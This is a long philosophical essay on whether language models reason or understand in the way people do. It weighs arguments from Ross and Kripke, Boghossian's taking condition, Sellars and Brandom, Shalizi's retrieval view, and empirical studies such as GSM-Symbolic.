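The argument from hallucinations is less persuasive than it first appears. If false statements reveal what a model is, a large fall in their number should be some evidence against Larrey's view. But on his account, better training would only improve the approximation. He would draw the same conclusion without hallucinations, so they don't support it. People's accuracy also depends on teaching and correction from outside. Larrey therefore needs a reason to think that people have an inner norm of truth as well, and for this he relies on the Catholic teaching that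 reason is inseparable from the soul.

Pope Leo XIV made a related claim in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. According to Esparza's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ on AI* (2026), no earlier pope had written about artificial intelligence at such length or in such detail. In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences or body, feel no joy or pain, and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He says they can copy the way people talk and analyse things, but "do not understand what they produce", because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom.

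Leo's examples suit his argument. Someone who had never loved anybody or been responsible for anything would plausibly miss something about love or responsibility, however much they read. It is much less obvious that understanding Euclid's proofs about triangles requires joy, pain or friendship. His reason for denying that machines understand might therefore hold for some subjects and not for others.

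Larrey and Leo each say that models lack both things engineers could try to supply, such as a body or senses, and things they could not, such as a soul. Only the claim about things they could not supply could justify the words "however much engineers add" in step 5. A camera, a microphone and a robot arm are not more records of what other people understood, so the argument from records does not rule them out. To rule out every possible extension, a defender has to show that no physical system could understand anything.

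### Does a calculator add?

The American philosopher James Ross tried to show exactly that. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, did not appeal to feelings or consciousness. He used the simplest reasoning he could find, such as adding two numbers. His argument has two premises:

- Some thinking, such as adding, has one definite form and no other.
- No physical process has one definite form and no other.
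- So that thinking cannot be a wholly physical process.

Ross supported the second premise with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who in 1982 invented a function he named "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

A calculator might have handled only numbers below 57, with every answer correct for both addition and quus. You could not tell from those answers which function it computes. You could test it on 68 + 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. An answer of 125 would rule out quus, but not a similar function that first differs from addition at some larger number.

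However many tests the calculator passes, some other function agrees with addition on all of them and differs later. Ross described one that would match addition for 10⁴⁰ years, longer than the conjectured life of the universe, and then give x + y + 1. He compared the problem to drawing a curve through a finite set of points, where another curve always fits just as well. He didn't think infinitely many results would help either, since two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones.

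Kripke argued that a calculator's wiring alone cannot settle whether it adds, even though its circuits carry digits from one column to the next. Real machines break down and run out of digits. When a calculator with an eight-digit display gives an error for a sum that is too large, we say that it adds but has a limited display. We have then decided which of its behaviours to count and which to excuse, and we can do this only because we already know from its designers what the machine is for.

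Peter Dillard, a critic of Ross, objected that computer circuits do have definite functions. For example, an AND gate differs from an OR gate. Feser replies, following Kripke, that a circuit that behaves like an AND gate might be a malfunctioning circuit of another kind, and its physical properties don't determine which it is. Dillard also suggested that the argument only shows a limit on what we can find out. Feser answers that Ross and Kripke both made a stronger claim, that even someone who knew every physical fact about the calculator would not find one that made it an adding machine.

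Ross's claim that the physical facts don't give a calculator a definite function is the most doubtful part of his argument. Those facts plausibly include what the calculator would do with inputs it never receives, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. If the laws of nature settle what the calculator would do in every case, it does have a definite function, although perhaps an untidy one that returns an error message for some inputs. Ross had to deny this. He accepted that nature has mathematical regularities, but held that a falling body satisfies some rival function just as well as it satisfies the physicist's equation. That claim is much broader than the one about calculators, and someone could reject it while accepting the point about malfunctions.

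Ross defended the other premise by considering what would follow from denying it. When you add 11 and 11, you are doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. If people only do something that resembles this, then nobody has ever made a valid inference, since a valid form of reasoning has to work in every case. Ross also thought the denial defeats itself. To say that people only simulate addition, you have to know what real addition is, and having that definite idea is already the kind of thinking you are denying. Ross held that a calculator has no such idea and "adds the way puppets walk".

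### The same argument applied to brains

The argument does not depend on text, training or prediction. If it is sound, it applies to anything wholly physical, including a brain. Ross accepted this, and wrote that if a human being were only a physical object, nothing would settle which program the human was running, because the human would be running none. Since people do add, he concluded that they are more than physical objects.

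Ross's argument doesn't support the view that brains do all our thinking but language models can't think. It puts brains, models and pocket calculators in the same group. On his account, the whole difference between people and machines comes from something immaterial that people have. Anyone more confident that thinking is physical than that Ross's premises are true will take the argument as a sign that one of the premises is wrong.

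It is also unclear why an immaterial mind would escape the problem. Kripke's example was originally about people. He asked what makes it true that you have always meant addition by "plus", and not quus. Your past answers fit both, and so does any mental picture you had at the time. Even if the words "I mean plus, not quus" went through your mind, someone could still ask what you meant by them.

Feser answers that the word "plus" is a sound or a mark that could have meant something else, but the concept of addition isn't a separate object with a meaning attached, so there is nothing to reinterpret. Kripke had considered a similar reply and found it "desperate", because it leaves the state of meaning addition "completely mysterious". Feser thinks a mystery is better than the incoherence of denying that anyone ever adds. He may be right, but if we can assume a basic state of meaning addition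 that needs no further explanation, we need a separate reason to think that a brain could not be in it. Calling the state immaterial also doesn't explain how it fixes a meaning.

The philosopher Robert Pasnau identified a possible mistake, which he called the content fallacy, in a related argument by Aquinas. Someone who thinks about a red sports car does not have a red thought. Likewise, addition may be a definite function even if the act of thinking about it is not definite in the same way. Feser replies that Ross does not infer one from the other, because he argues separately that the thinking itself is definite. That is a fair defence of the logic, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the claim that denying definite thought is self-defeating.

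The fact that brain damage can impair thought does not refute Ross or Feser. Aquinas already knew that injuries can stop people from thinking, and Feser agrees that human thought normally needs a brain. He denies only that the brain is sufficient for thought. Adler took the same position.

### What each version predicts

One version of this view holds that thought is immaterial and that no machine could ever understand, but it does not predict that machines will fail at any particular task. Ross allowed that machines get the results we do, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". He also held that a person who makes a mistake in a sum may still be adding, while a calculator that gets every sum right is not. The OpenAI model's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture therefore does not weaken his position, nor does a hallucinated citation support it. Adler, by contrast, accepted that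 a machine's conversation could count against his view.

A view that makes no predictions about behaviour could still be true, but the mistakes of current models are not evidence for it, and it cannot be used to predict what future models will be able to do. The case for it has to rest on arguments such as Ross's.

The version that makes experience of the world the requirement is easier to test. It predicts that models trained only on text will do worst on things that writers leave out because readers know them from having a body, such as how a full cup behaves when you carry it upstairs. Models should do better in mathematics, where more of the subject is written down. It also predicts that cameras, touch sensors and practice in handling objects will improve a model's grasp of physical things in ways that more text won't.

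If those predictions are correct, the difference between people and models is probably not radical, because contact with the world comes in degrees. A system can have more or fewer senses, and can act on things often or never. Understanding might appear only above some threshold of contact. The difference would then be superficial in Adler's sense, and a more elaborate model could cross the threshold.

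A defender could instead say that a machine needs felt experience, not just sensors. Leo's mention of joy and pain suggests this view. Adding a camera would then not settle the dispute, because people could still disagree about whether the machine felt anything. The defender would have to show both that machines cannot have feelings and that understanding depends on them. The second claim is believable for grief or friendship, but it needs an argument for Euclid's proofs, and neither Larrey nor Leo gives one.

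## The case that reasoning means answering to reasons

Another argument for a difference in kind starts from the view that reasoning means holding a conclusion because you take your premises to support it, and being answerable for having done so. A language model might write the same text as a person without doing either. This argument doesn't depend on claims about souls, feelings or bodies.

### Wet streets

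The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) gives an everyday example in *What is inference?*. You wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. You conclude that the streets are wet, and this affects which shoes you put on. The three sentences are only an argument, which anyone could write down without believing it. The inference is your movement from the first two beliefs to the third.

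One thought can also set off another without any inference. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought reliably causes the second, and does so because of its content. But the man does not treat his fun as evidence of suffering. Boghossian's explanation of what is missing is the taking condition, which has two parts:

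- The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion.
- The thinker draws the conclusion because of this.

Suppose you give a language model the two premises about rain, and it concludes that the streets are wet. Rain and wet streets occur together so often in text that the model could have reached this answer by association, ignoring the "if" sentence. You could check by changing that sentence to say that if it rained last night, the streets are dry. If the model then concludes that the streets are dry, it has used the premise. But it still might not meet the taking condition, because a mechanism could respond to "if" sentences without anything in it that amounts to regarding the premises as support. Asking the model to explain its answer wouldn't settle this, because we would then have to ask what produced the explanation.

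Human reasoning raises a similar difficulty. Hardly anyone thinks "these premises support that conclusion" while deciding which shoes to wear. Boghossian replies that the taking is usually tacit. When you first get a phone, you learn the steps for unlocking it, but later you follow them without thinking about them and try to recall them only when something goes wrong. His reply is plausible, but it makes models harder to exclude. If people can meet the condition without consciously thinking about support, the absence of such a thought in a model does not show that the model fails to meet it.

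Boghossian excludes machines mainly because we don't hold them responsible for how well they reason. He wants the notion of inference that we use to judge how rational someone is. When you infer in this sense, you make the premises your reason for the conclusion, and other people can assess that reason as good or bad and hold you responsible for how well you reasoned. Digestion can also go well or badly, but you don't control it, so nobody blames you when it goes badly. Machine inferences are "out", he writes, because at best we hold the machines' designers, builders or users responsible.

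This settles a large question quickly, and Boghossian says openly that he is stipulating which sense of "inference" interests him. It gives a clear sense in which models don't infer, but it doesn't show which of the abilities behind a person's inferences they lack. The difference would be radical if inference were a basic phenomenon that nothing else explains, and *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016) reports that Boghossian has argued that it is. But he also conjectures that children acquire the idea of one thing following from another at around three or four, which leaves room for a more gradual explanation.

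### The space of reasons

The idea that a thinker must be able to answer for a claim owes much to *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Suppose someone says "This is green" only when she is looking at a green thing in good light. Other people can rely on her remark much as they would on a thermometer. Sellars thought that this reliability gives the remark some authority, but that the remark expresses knowledge only if she recognises that authority. To do so, she has to know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. So she can't know that this one thing is green unless she knows many other things.

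Sellars wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in the "space of reasons", which concerns "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describe it empirically. In this respect, saying that someone knows something is like saying that she owes ten pounds. Facts about her brain may be relevant, but describing her brain is not the same as saying that she has the knowledge or the debt.

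This seems to make a first observation impossible, since every observation requires earlier knowledge. Sellars answered that the speaker only has to be able to cite earlier cases now, even if she didn't know about them at the time. A child might say "green" many times as a trained response and later remember those occasions as evidence that she gets colours right. This helps the gradualist, because it describes how someone could enter the space of reasons through training, without any single remark being the point of entry.

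Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Sellars, illustrates the same view in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* with an imagined parrot trained to say "That's red" exactly when a person would. The parrot and the person both respond reliably to red things, in the same general way that iron responds to its environment by rusting in some conditions and not in others. But the person can also tell that a red thing is coloured, that a scarlet thing is red, and that a thing red all over isn't green. She can use "That's red" as a reason for something else, and other people can ask her for reasons for saying it. The parrot can do none of this, so the noise means nothing to it, although it may mean something to us.

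A language model trained only on text is nearly the parrot's opposite. It can state that a scarlet scarf is red, but it has never responded to an actual scarf. Brandom thinks both abilities are necessary. Echoing Kant, he calls moves within language "empty" if no moves lead into language from the world.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies Brandom's classification of inferentialist views to language models. Inferentialism holds that a sentence's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. Hyper-inferentialism counts only inferences between sentences, whereas Brandom's strong inferentialism also counts the perceptual circumstances in which someone may properly say something. The paper concludes that text-only models may fit the hyper version but not the strong one, while models that also process images could fit the strong one. If so, adding image processing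 can supply the perceptual part of what Brandom requires.

Brandom also requires endorsement. In his 2018 lectures, *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, he describes making a claim as committing yourself and so making yourself responsible. Speakers keep track of what others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it, which he calls scorekeeping. An encyclopedia contains many correct connections between claims, but it doesn't keep track of anyone's commitments or entitlements.

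### Reason as an addition

The philosopher Matthew Boyle argues that rationality does not belong on a list to work through, which is how engineers might read these requirements. He defends what he calls a transformative theory, on which reason changes what perceiving and wanting are. He contrasts it with an additive theory, on which people perceive and want things much as other animals do, and also have a power to reflect on what they perceive and want. A dog that sees rain may run for shelter. When you see rain, you can judge that it is raining and give what you see as your reason. For Boyle, this is a different kind of seeing from the dog's, not the same kind with a power of reflection added.

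Boyle argues that additive theories inherit two problems from Cartesian dualism. First, if perception is in itself independent of reason, how could it give reason something to reason about, and not merely trigger it? Second, if my reason only supervises an animal's perceptions and desires, it is unclear why I should call that animal "I" and not "it".

If Boyle is right, a model cannot become a reasoner by elaboration, which adds new capacities and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. On his view, reason changes a person's other capacities as well. Storing a model's notes would not give it the kind of memory a person has, because a person's memories are already things she can offer as reasons and can doubt. Adding a separate reasoning module would not help either, because it would leave the model's other capacities as they were.

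However, someone could accept everything Boyle says about people and still think that training might transform a model. Boyle's theory concerns what rational capacities are and leaves open how a creature might come to have them. Post-training typically changes weights that the network uses throughout its processing, so it resembles adding a part less than giving a model a search engine does. A transformation can also depend on a threshold, as freezing does. The difference would then be superficial, and Boyle's two problems for additive theories do not rule that out.

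The theory itself faces objections. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all, which is hard to believe of an animal such as a hawk. In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler finds an additive element in Boyle's recent work, which treats a basic self-awareness as part of the nature of human minds but reflection as a further accomplishment. If reflection is an addition even in people, it is less clear which parts of rationality could not be an addition.

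### What the Tortoise said

The best-known problem for the taking condition comes from a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll has the two characters discuss a piece of Euclid's first proposition:

(A) If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third line.

(Z) So those two sides have the same length.

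The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles needs D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and months later he is still adding statements of this kind to his notebook.

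Suppose that taking is a belief that A and B support Z, and that this belief works as another premise. Then getting from the enlarged set of premises to Z is a new inference, which needs a new taking, and so on without end. Acquiring the belief also leads to a regress. In McHugh and Way's example, the belief is that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. You would normally infer this from a general principle about fingerprints, but that inference would need its own taking.

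Boghossian thinks he can stop both regresses. He says the most basic takings come from intuition. It just strikes you that whenever "p" and "if p, then q" are true, "q" must be true. To explain how a taking leads to a conclusion, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention guides the stroke without further reasoning when the ball arrives.

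The tennis example shows that a general state can control what someone does without becoming a premise. But if a state can do this directly, a disposition to go from premises to conclusion might do it too, without the person representing the premises as supporting the conclusion. Wright (2012) concluded that philosophers should drop the taking condition. *Inference and the taking condition* proposes keeping it by treating taking as an aspect of believing the premises, not as a separate belief.

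Carroll's dialogue also applies to chains of thought. A model can write "Z follows from A and B" before it writes Z, and the extra sentence may well help it get the answer right. But the sentence is another premise, like the ones Achilles adds to his notebook. Something in the network still has to get from the premises to Z, just as something in a person does.

### Plovers, children and light bulbs

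The taking condition also seems to exclude too many thinkers. A frog will snap up one metal pellet after another as they roll past. A nesting piping plover is more flexible. It pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines new information with what it has stored, yet a plover probably has no concept of support. Psychologists since Helmholtz have also described the visual system as making unconscious inferences, and nobody thinks it reflects on them.

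Boghossian counts children as reasoners, noting that they start saying "so what?" rather early, but he excludes plovers and the visual system because he doubts that they have the required control. He objects to Kornblith that the depressive's thoughts also interact because of their content, yet the depressive infers nothing. That is fair, but the taking condition isn't the only way to exclude the depressive. McHugh and Way suggest that he might lack the aim of reasoning or the right kind of disposition, or might not be following a rule. They accept a weaker condition, on which someone who infers treats the premises as if they supported the conclusion, but needn't have any thought about support. Her inference is defensible only if the premises do support the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, adds that the taking condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge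 we ordinarily think we get by inference.

Mark Richard doubts that even adults perform most of their inferences. In his example, your light won't go on, and it occurs to you that you probably pulled out a wire when you changed the bulb. An unnoticed process produced that conclusion, but Richard thinks you are responsible for it because you can now keep it or reject it. A model that drafts an answer and then checks it does something similar. Boghossian replies that deciding whether to keep the conclusion takes explicit reasoning, so not all reasoning can go unnoticed. He is right, but Richard's example still suggests that the step we most naturally call the inference can happen without anyone controlling it.

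### Less demanding accounts

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum explain inference without appealing to responsibility. They think its core is a bare inferential transition, a step between language-like mental representations that follows a rule built into the system's architecture. The system doesn't need to represent the rule, so there is no missing premise for the Tortoise to ask for. They think such a transition is enough for implicit taking, and that explicit taking also requires a disposition to endorse the step. The depressive's habit doesn't qualify because it links two particular thoughts whatever their structure, whereas a rule for "if" sentences works with any subject matter.

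Nicholas Shea makes a related distinction between transitions that depend on specific contents and those that do not. A disposition to go from "dog" to "barks" is useful only for dogs, while the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q" works for any subject. Shea holds that human reasoning uses both kinds and that a basic neural network relies on the first, although engineers have built systems that combine the two.

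Cameron Buckner proposes a less demanding standard, which does not require logical form. He argues that an animal without language can make a rational inference by judging that its situation resembles others in which some action was appropriate. The judgement must respond to the features that serve as the animal's reasons, and those features must fit how its environment works. The plover could meet this standard by treating one familiar animal as harmless.

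On these accounts, whether a model infers that the streets are wet depends on how it reaches that conclusion. A useful first test for Shea or for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would be to replace rain and streets with nonsense words and see whether the model still draws the right conclusion. Researchers would also have to look for the mechanism responsible and decide whether a network's vectors have the kind of structure these accounts require. The results could differ between tasks, or between short and long arguments. This makes a difference of degree, or a superficial difference of kind, much easier to defend.

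None of this shows that Boghossian is wrong about responsibility. The less demanding accounts explain how a system gets from premises to a conclusion, while he mainly wants to explain when someone deserves credit or blame for doing so. But if only credit and blame separate people from models, a model could draw every conclusion a person does, by the same kind of steps, and still not reason in his sense. Many people who deny that models reason have in mind a requirement that is harder to meet.

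### When a model withdraws a claim

Brandom describes understanding a claim as a practical ability to tell what follows from it, what supports it and what is incompatible with it. Suppose a model writes that all prime numbers are odd, and the user points out that 2 is prime. The model then writes that the claim was wrong and holds only for primes greater than 2. It seems to meet part of Brandom's standard, because it has treated an even prime as incompatible with its claim and kept the part that is true.

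One exchange is weak evidence, though. If the model would have withdrawn its claim just as readily when the user offered 9 as an even prime, it was responding to disagreement rather than to the counterexample. It should also give up whatever it derived from the false claim, such as that the sum of any two primes is even. We can test these things, and a model might do well on some and badly on others.

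Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but calls this a simulation of assertion because chatbots lack normative standing. On this view, a person who withdraws a claim gives up a commitment, but a chatbot that does so never had one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise uses Brandom to distinguish contributing to communication from participating in the inferential game.

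Sambrotta also argues that models respond only to statistical norms about which tokens occur together, and that post-training does not change this. This part of the case is less convincing because it infers what a model can do from how engineers trained it, which comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. We could also describe the changes in a child's brain without mentioning norms, but that wouldn't show that the child hasn't learned any.

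The point about commitment is harder to answer. Brandom retells a story from Sellars about John, who sells ties. Under his shop's new electric lights, John keeps calling blue ties green. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without endorsing that claim. A model can write "It looks green" too, but this withholds endorsement only if something would count as the model endorsing a claim. The best candidate is how the model uses the claim afterwards, such as whether it relies on the claim in later steps, defends it against bad objections and refuses to contradict it. But if the model withdraws its claim about primes today and makes it again in a new conversation tomorrow, it is hard to say what the withdrawal committed it to. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, makes the related point that a model may refer to things successfully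 and still produce false or unstable statements about them.

Engineers could reduce this instability by storing withdrawals and feeding them into later conversations. This would not fully meet Brandom's standard, because commitments and entitlements are statuses that speakers attribute to one another. Whether a model has them may depend partly on whether people are willing to treat it as having them. Sambrotta discusses a graded view, on which chatbots make proto-assertions like children early in learning to speak, but rejects it on the grounds that models lack even partial sensitivity to the norms of inference. Sambrotta prefers to see conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

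Parents often hold a toddler to her words before she fully understands what she has promised, and a child may do the same with a doll. Unlike the doll, the toddler gradually starts to keep her promises and to object when others break theirs. If a model did these things reliably, its critics would have to say what the toddler has that the model lacks. Brandom's 2018 lectures list the prospects for conceptual understanding in non-living computers among the questions his approach should help investigate.

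## The case that language models are retrieval systems

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks a language model is more like a library's card catalogue than a toddler, since the model and the catalogue both put people in touch with what others have written. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he writes that worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable minds makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

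If he is right, asking whether models reason as people do is a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made that term famous in 1949 with the example of a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor wrongly assumes that the university is another building.

### Catalogues, markets and bureaucracies

Shalizi credits the idea to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, and they developed it with two social scientists. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups language models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Some of these technologies pass on what people have learned, while others coordinate large numbers of people by reducing a complicated situation to a simple summary, such as a price. A market can respond sensibly when a tin mine closes, though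 nobody thinks the market understands tin. The price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even though few of them know why the price rose.

On this account, a language model is a summary of an enormous amount of text. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a "category error" to expect these models to grow into agents with motives of their own.

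But something can belong to both categories. A human interpreter passes on what other people say and also thinks. Shalizi himself retells an example from January 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to test the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, before their computer arrived. Simon gave index cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each acted as one subroutine or one part of the memory. Together they proved the theorems. Nobody had to follow a whole proof, so it's debatable whether the group understood any of them. But the group was a social organisation that worked through proofs, so calling a model a social technology doesn't show that it can't reason.

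Farrell and colleagues say that people can perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it and set new goals, and that making language models larger won't supply these abilities. But they see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have them, since human brains do. This position rules out what Adler calls a radical difference.

### How a retrieval system answers a new question

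Unlike a card catalogue, which covers only the books a library owns, a language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before. Shalizi explains this ability with two ideas from statistics, conditioning and smoothing.

Engineers fit a model to reproduce the distribution of text in its training data, which is roughly how often each sequence of words occurs. A prompt narrows this down to the text that tends to come after such a prompt, and the output is a random draw from that narrower distribution. This is conditioning. It is why Shalizi isn't impressed when someone tells a model to be an agent and it writes like one. He thinks it is only producing the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. (He acknowledges that post-training aims at a somewhat different distribution from that of the original text.)

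If a prompt has never occurred before, the training data contains no continuations to draw from. Smoothing fills the gap by borrowing from similar cases. A simple version, kernel smoothing, takes a weighted average:

estimate(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are past cases, the yᵢ are their outcomes, and K measures how similar each past case is to the new one. Suppose you want to price a flat of 94 square metres, and no flat of that size has ever sold. One of 90 square metres sold for £300,000 and one of 100 for £340,000. If the first gets a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, the estimate is £316,000.

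Shalizi describes attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, as a form of kernel smoothing. It determines which different-looking contexts the model treats as similar. Perhaps nobody has ever asked how to get candle wax out of a kilt, but a model can draw on what people have written about wax on tablecloths and about cleaning wool. Smoothing can also make the model ignore differences that matter. If it treated polyester like wool, it might recommend an iron hot enough to melt the fabric.

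The weak point of this explanation is the word "similar". A model that treats two contexts as similar when they have the same logical form could go from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q" on a subject it has never read about. Shea counts this kind of step as inference, as do Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Smoothing would then describe how the model reasons, rather than being an alternative to reasoning. Shalizi says his argument doesn't depend on what goes on inside the models, but I think it has to, because only evidence from inside them could show which similarities they use.

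### Formulas

In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk to a workshop on AI and culture, Shalizi (2026) calls generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis". He accepts that models produce text they could not have memorised, but he thinks they can do this because they have learned formulas, including templates, stereotypes and genres.

Much of human culture is formulaic too. Singers of oral epics rely on stock phrases, and scientific papers within a field follow much the same plan. Shalizi doesn't mean this as a criticism, since following a tradition saves people from thinking everything through for themselves. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between "intelligence", which individuals have, and "intellect", which is intelligence that a community has stored and can hand down. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have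 invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks language models give us access to intellect but are not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence".

Part of his evidence is a method for estimating how much each training document influenced a given response. But a document can influence a response without the model having stored the answer, just as the teacher who taught you long division has influenced every division you have done since without telling you the answers. Long division is also a formula that people hand down, and applying it to new numbers means working something out. So even if models rely on formulas, they might use some of them to reason.

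Shalizi also points to a mathematical limit. A language model's next token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, and no system of that type can learn certain patterns exactly, such as matching nested brackets to any depth. This limit alone doesn't separate models from people, because people have limited memories too. Most of us lose track of "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Shalizi makes a more testable claim when he says models often learn shortcuts that "work very badly out-of-distribution", meaning on problems unlike those in their training data.

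### Explanations that sound right

Floridi, Morley and colleagues make a similar case about explanation in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). If you come home to a wet lawn and conclude that it rained, you have inferred a possible cause from an effect, which the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction. Inference to the best explanation also compares possible explanations. If your laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, a friend might have borrowed it, but a broken lock would make a burglary more likely.

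Ask a model why your car won't start on a cold morning, and it may mention a weak battery and thickened oil before settling on the battery. That looks like a comparison. Floridi and colleagues think the model has only absorbed many written explanations of car trouble, which often end by naming the likeliest cause. They put the difference in terms of Bayes' theorem:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence and on how likely it was beforehand. On this view, a language model generates plausible hypotheses but never checks them against the world. It also tends to offer an explanation when a person would say she needs more information.

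A model without tools can't test a car battery as a mechanic would, but neither can a mechanic on the telephone. Both can move on to another cause if you tell them that the battery is new and the headlights are bright. Floridi and colleagues reply that having to add outside systems to a model "only proves the point". Needing those systems does show that the model alone lacks something, but if a tool can supply it, the difference is at most superficial.

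When a model outperforms people on a test, proponents of the retrieval view are also quick to suggest that it may have seen many similar examples. That may be true, but if they can explain every success this way, their view is testable only if some other result would count against it. They do propose a test, predicting that people will adapt when the problem is changed slightly, while the model may fail.

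### Seven fault lines

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides judgement into seven stages and argues that people and language models differ at every one.

| Stage | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begin with perception and social contact | Begin with text |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
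| Experience | Use memories, intuitive physics and concepts | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that guide them | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Use causal models and imagine alternatives | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake | Calculate probabilities |

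Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it "epistemia" when plausible language replaces checking whether something is true. They think this is harmful even when the answers are correct, because people stop checking.

Some of the seven comparisons are better than others. Models trained only on text lack perception, and that matters if understanding requires reception. The parsing comparison seems unfair, because splitting text into tokens is only a model's first step. That step is more like the eye turning light into nerve signals than like recognising a face. The experiments on "The keys to the cabinet" showed that later stages of processing keep track of whether the subject is plural.

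The claim that models "lack metacognition entirely" is too strong. A model has to output something, but it can output "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this answer is only words, not a sign of real uncertainty. We can test that by checking whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice answers roughly matched how often those answers were right. This doesn't show that the models reflect on what they know, but it would be hard to explain if they had no measure of uncertainty at all.

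### Rating the news

Quattrociocchi also worked on an experiment that supports the retrieval view. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared these ratings with those of NewsGuard, whose experts assess sites against set criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, and two models rated about a third of them as unreliable. The models were also more likely to misclassify a reliable site if it leaned right.

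The researchers then gave the models only a site's web address. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT did almost as well with the address alone, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.79. Most likely, the models were retrieving reputations they had learned in training. But people do this too, and most would say whether they trust the BBC without first reading its homepage. The experiment shows that models retrieve when retrieval works, but it doesn't test what they do when retrieval fails.

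*What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Scientific American, 2026) describes a comparison of six models with 50 people. People justified their ratings by referring to outside facts, earlier events and experience, whereas the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. Quattrociocchi concludes that "where a human judges, a model correlates." That is a lot to infer from justifications, since people's and models' explanations of how they reached an answer are not always accurate.

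### When the familiar answer is wrong

A better test is to change a task so that a memorised pattern gives the wrong answer. If models rely on retrieval, they should do well on common problems and badly on unusual versions of them.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Familiarity clearly mattered a great deal. But the chance of guessing an unlikely sentence exactly is close to zero, so even 13% suggests that GPT-4 could sometimes apply the procedure.

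In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. School problems usually require every number, so following the familiar pattern led to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested.

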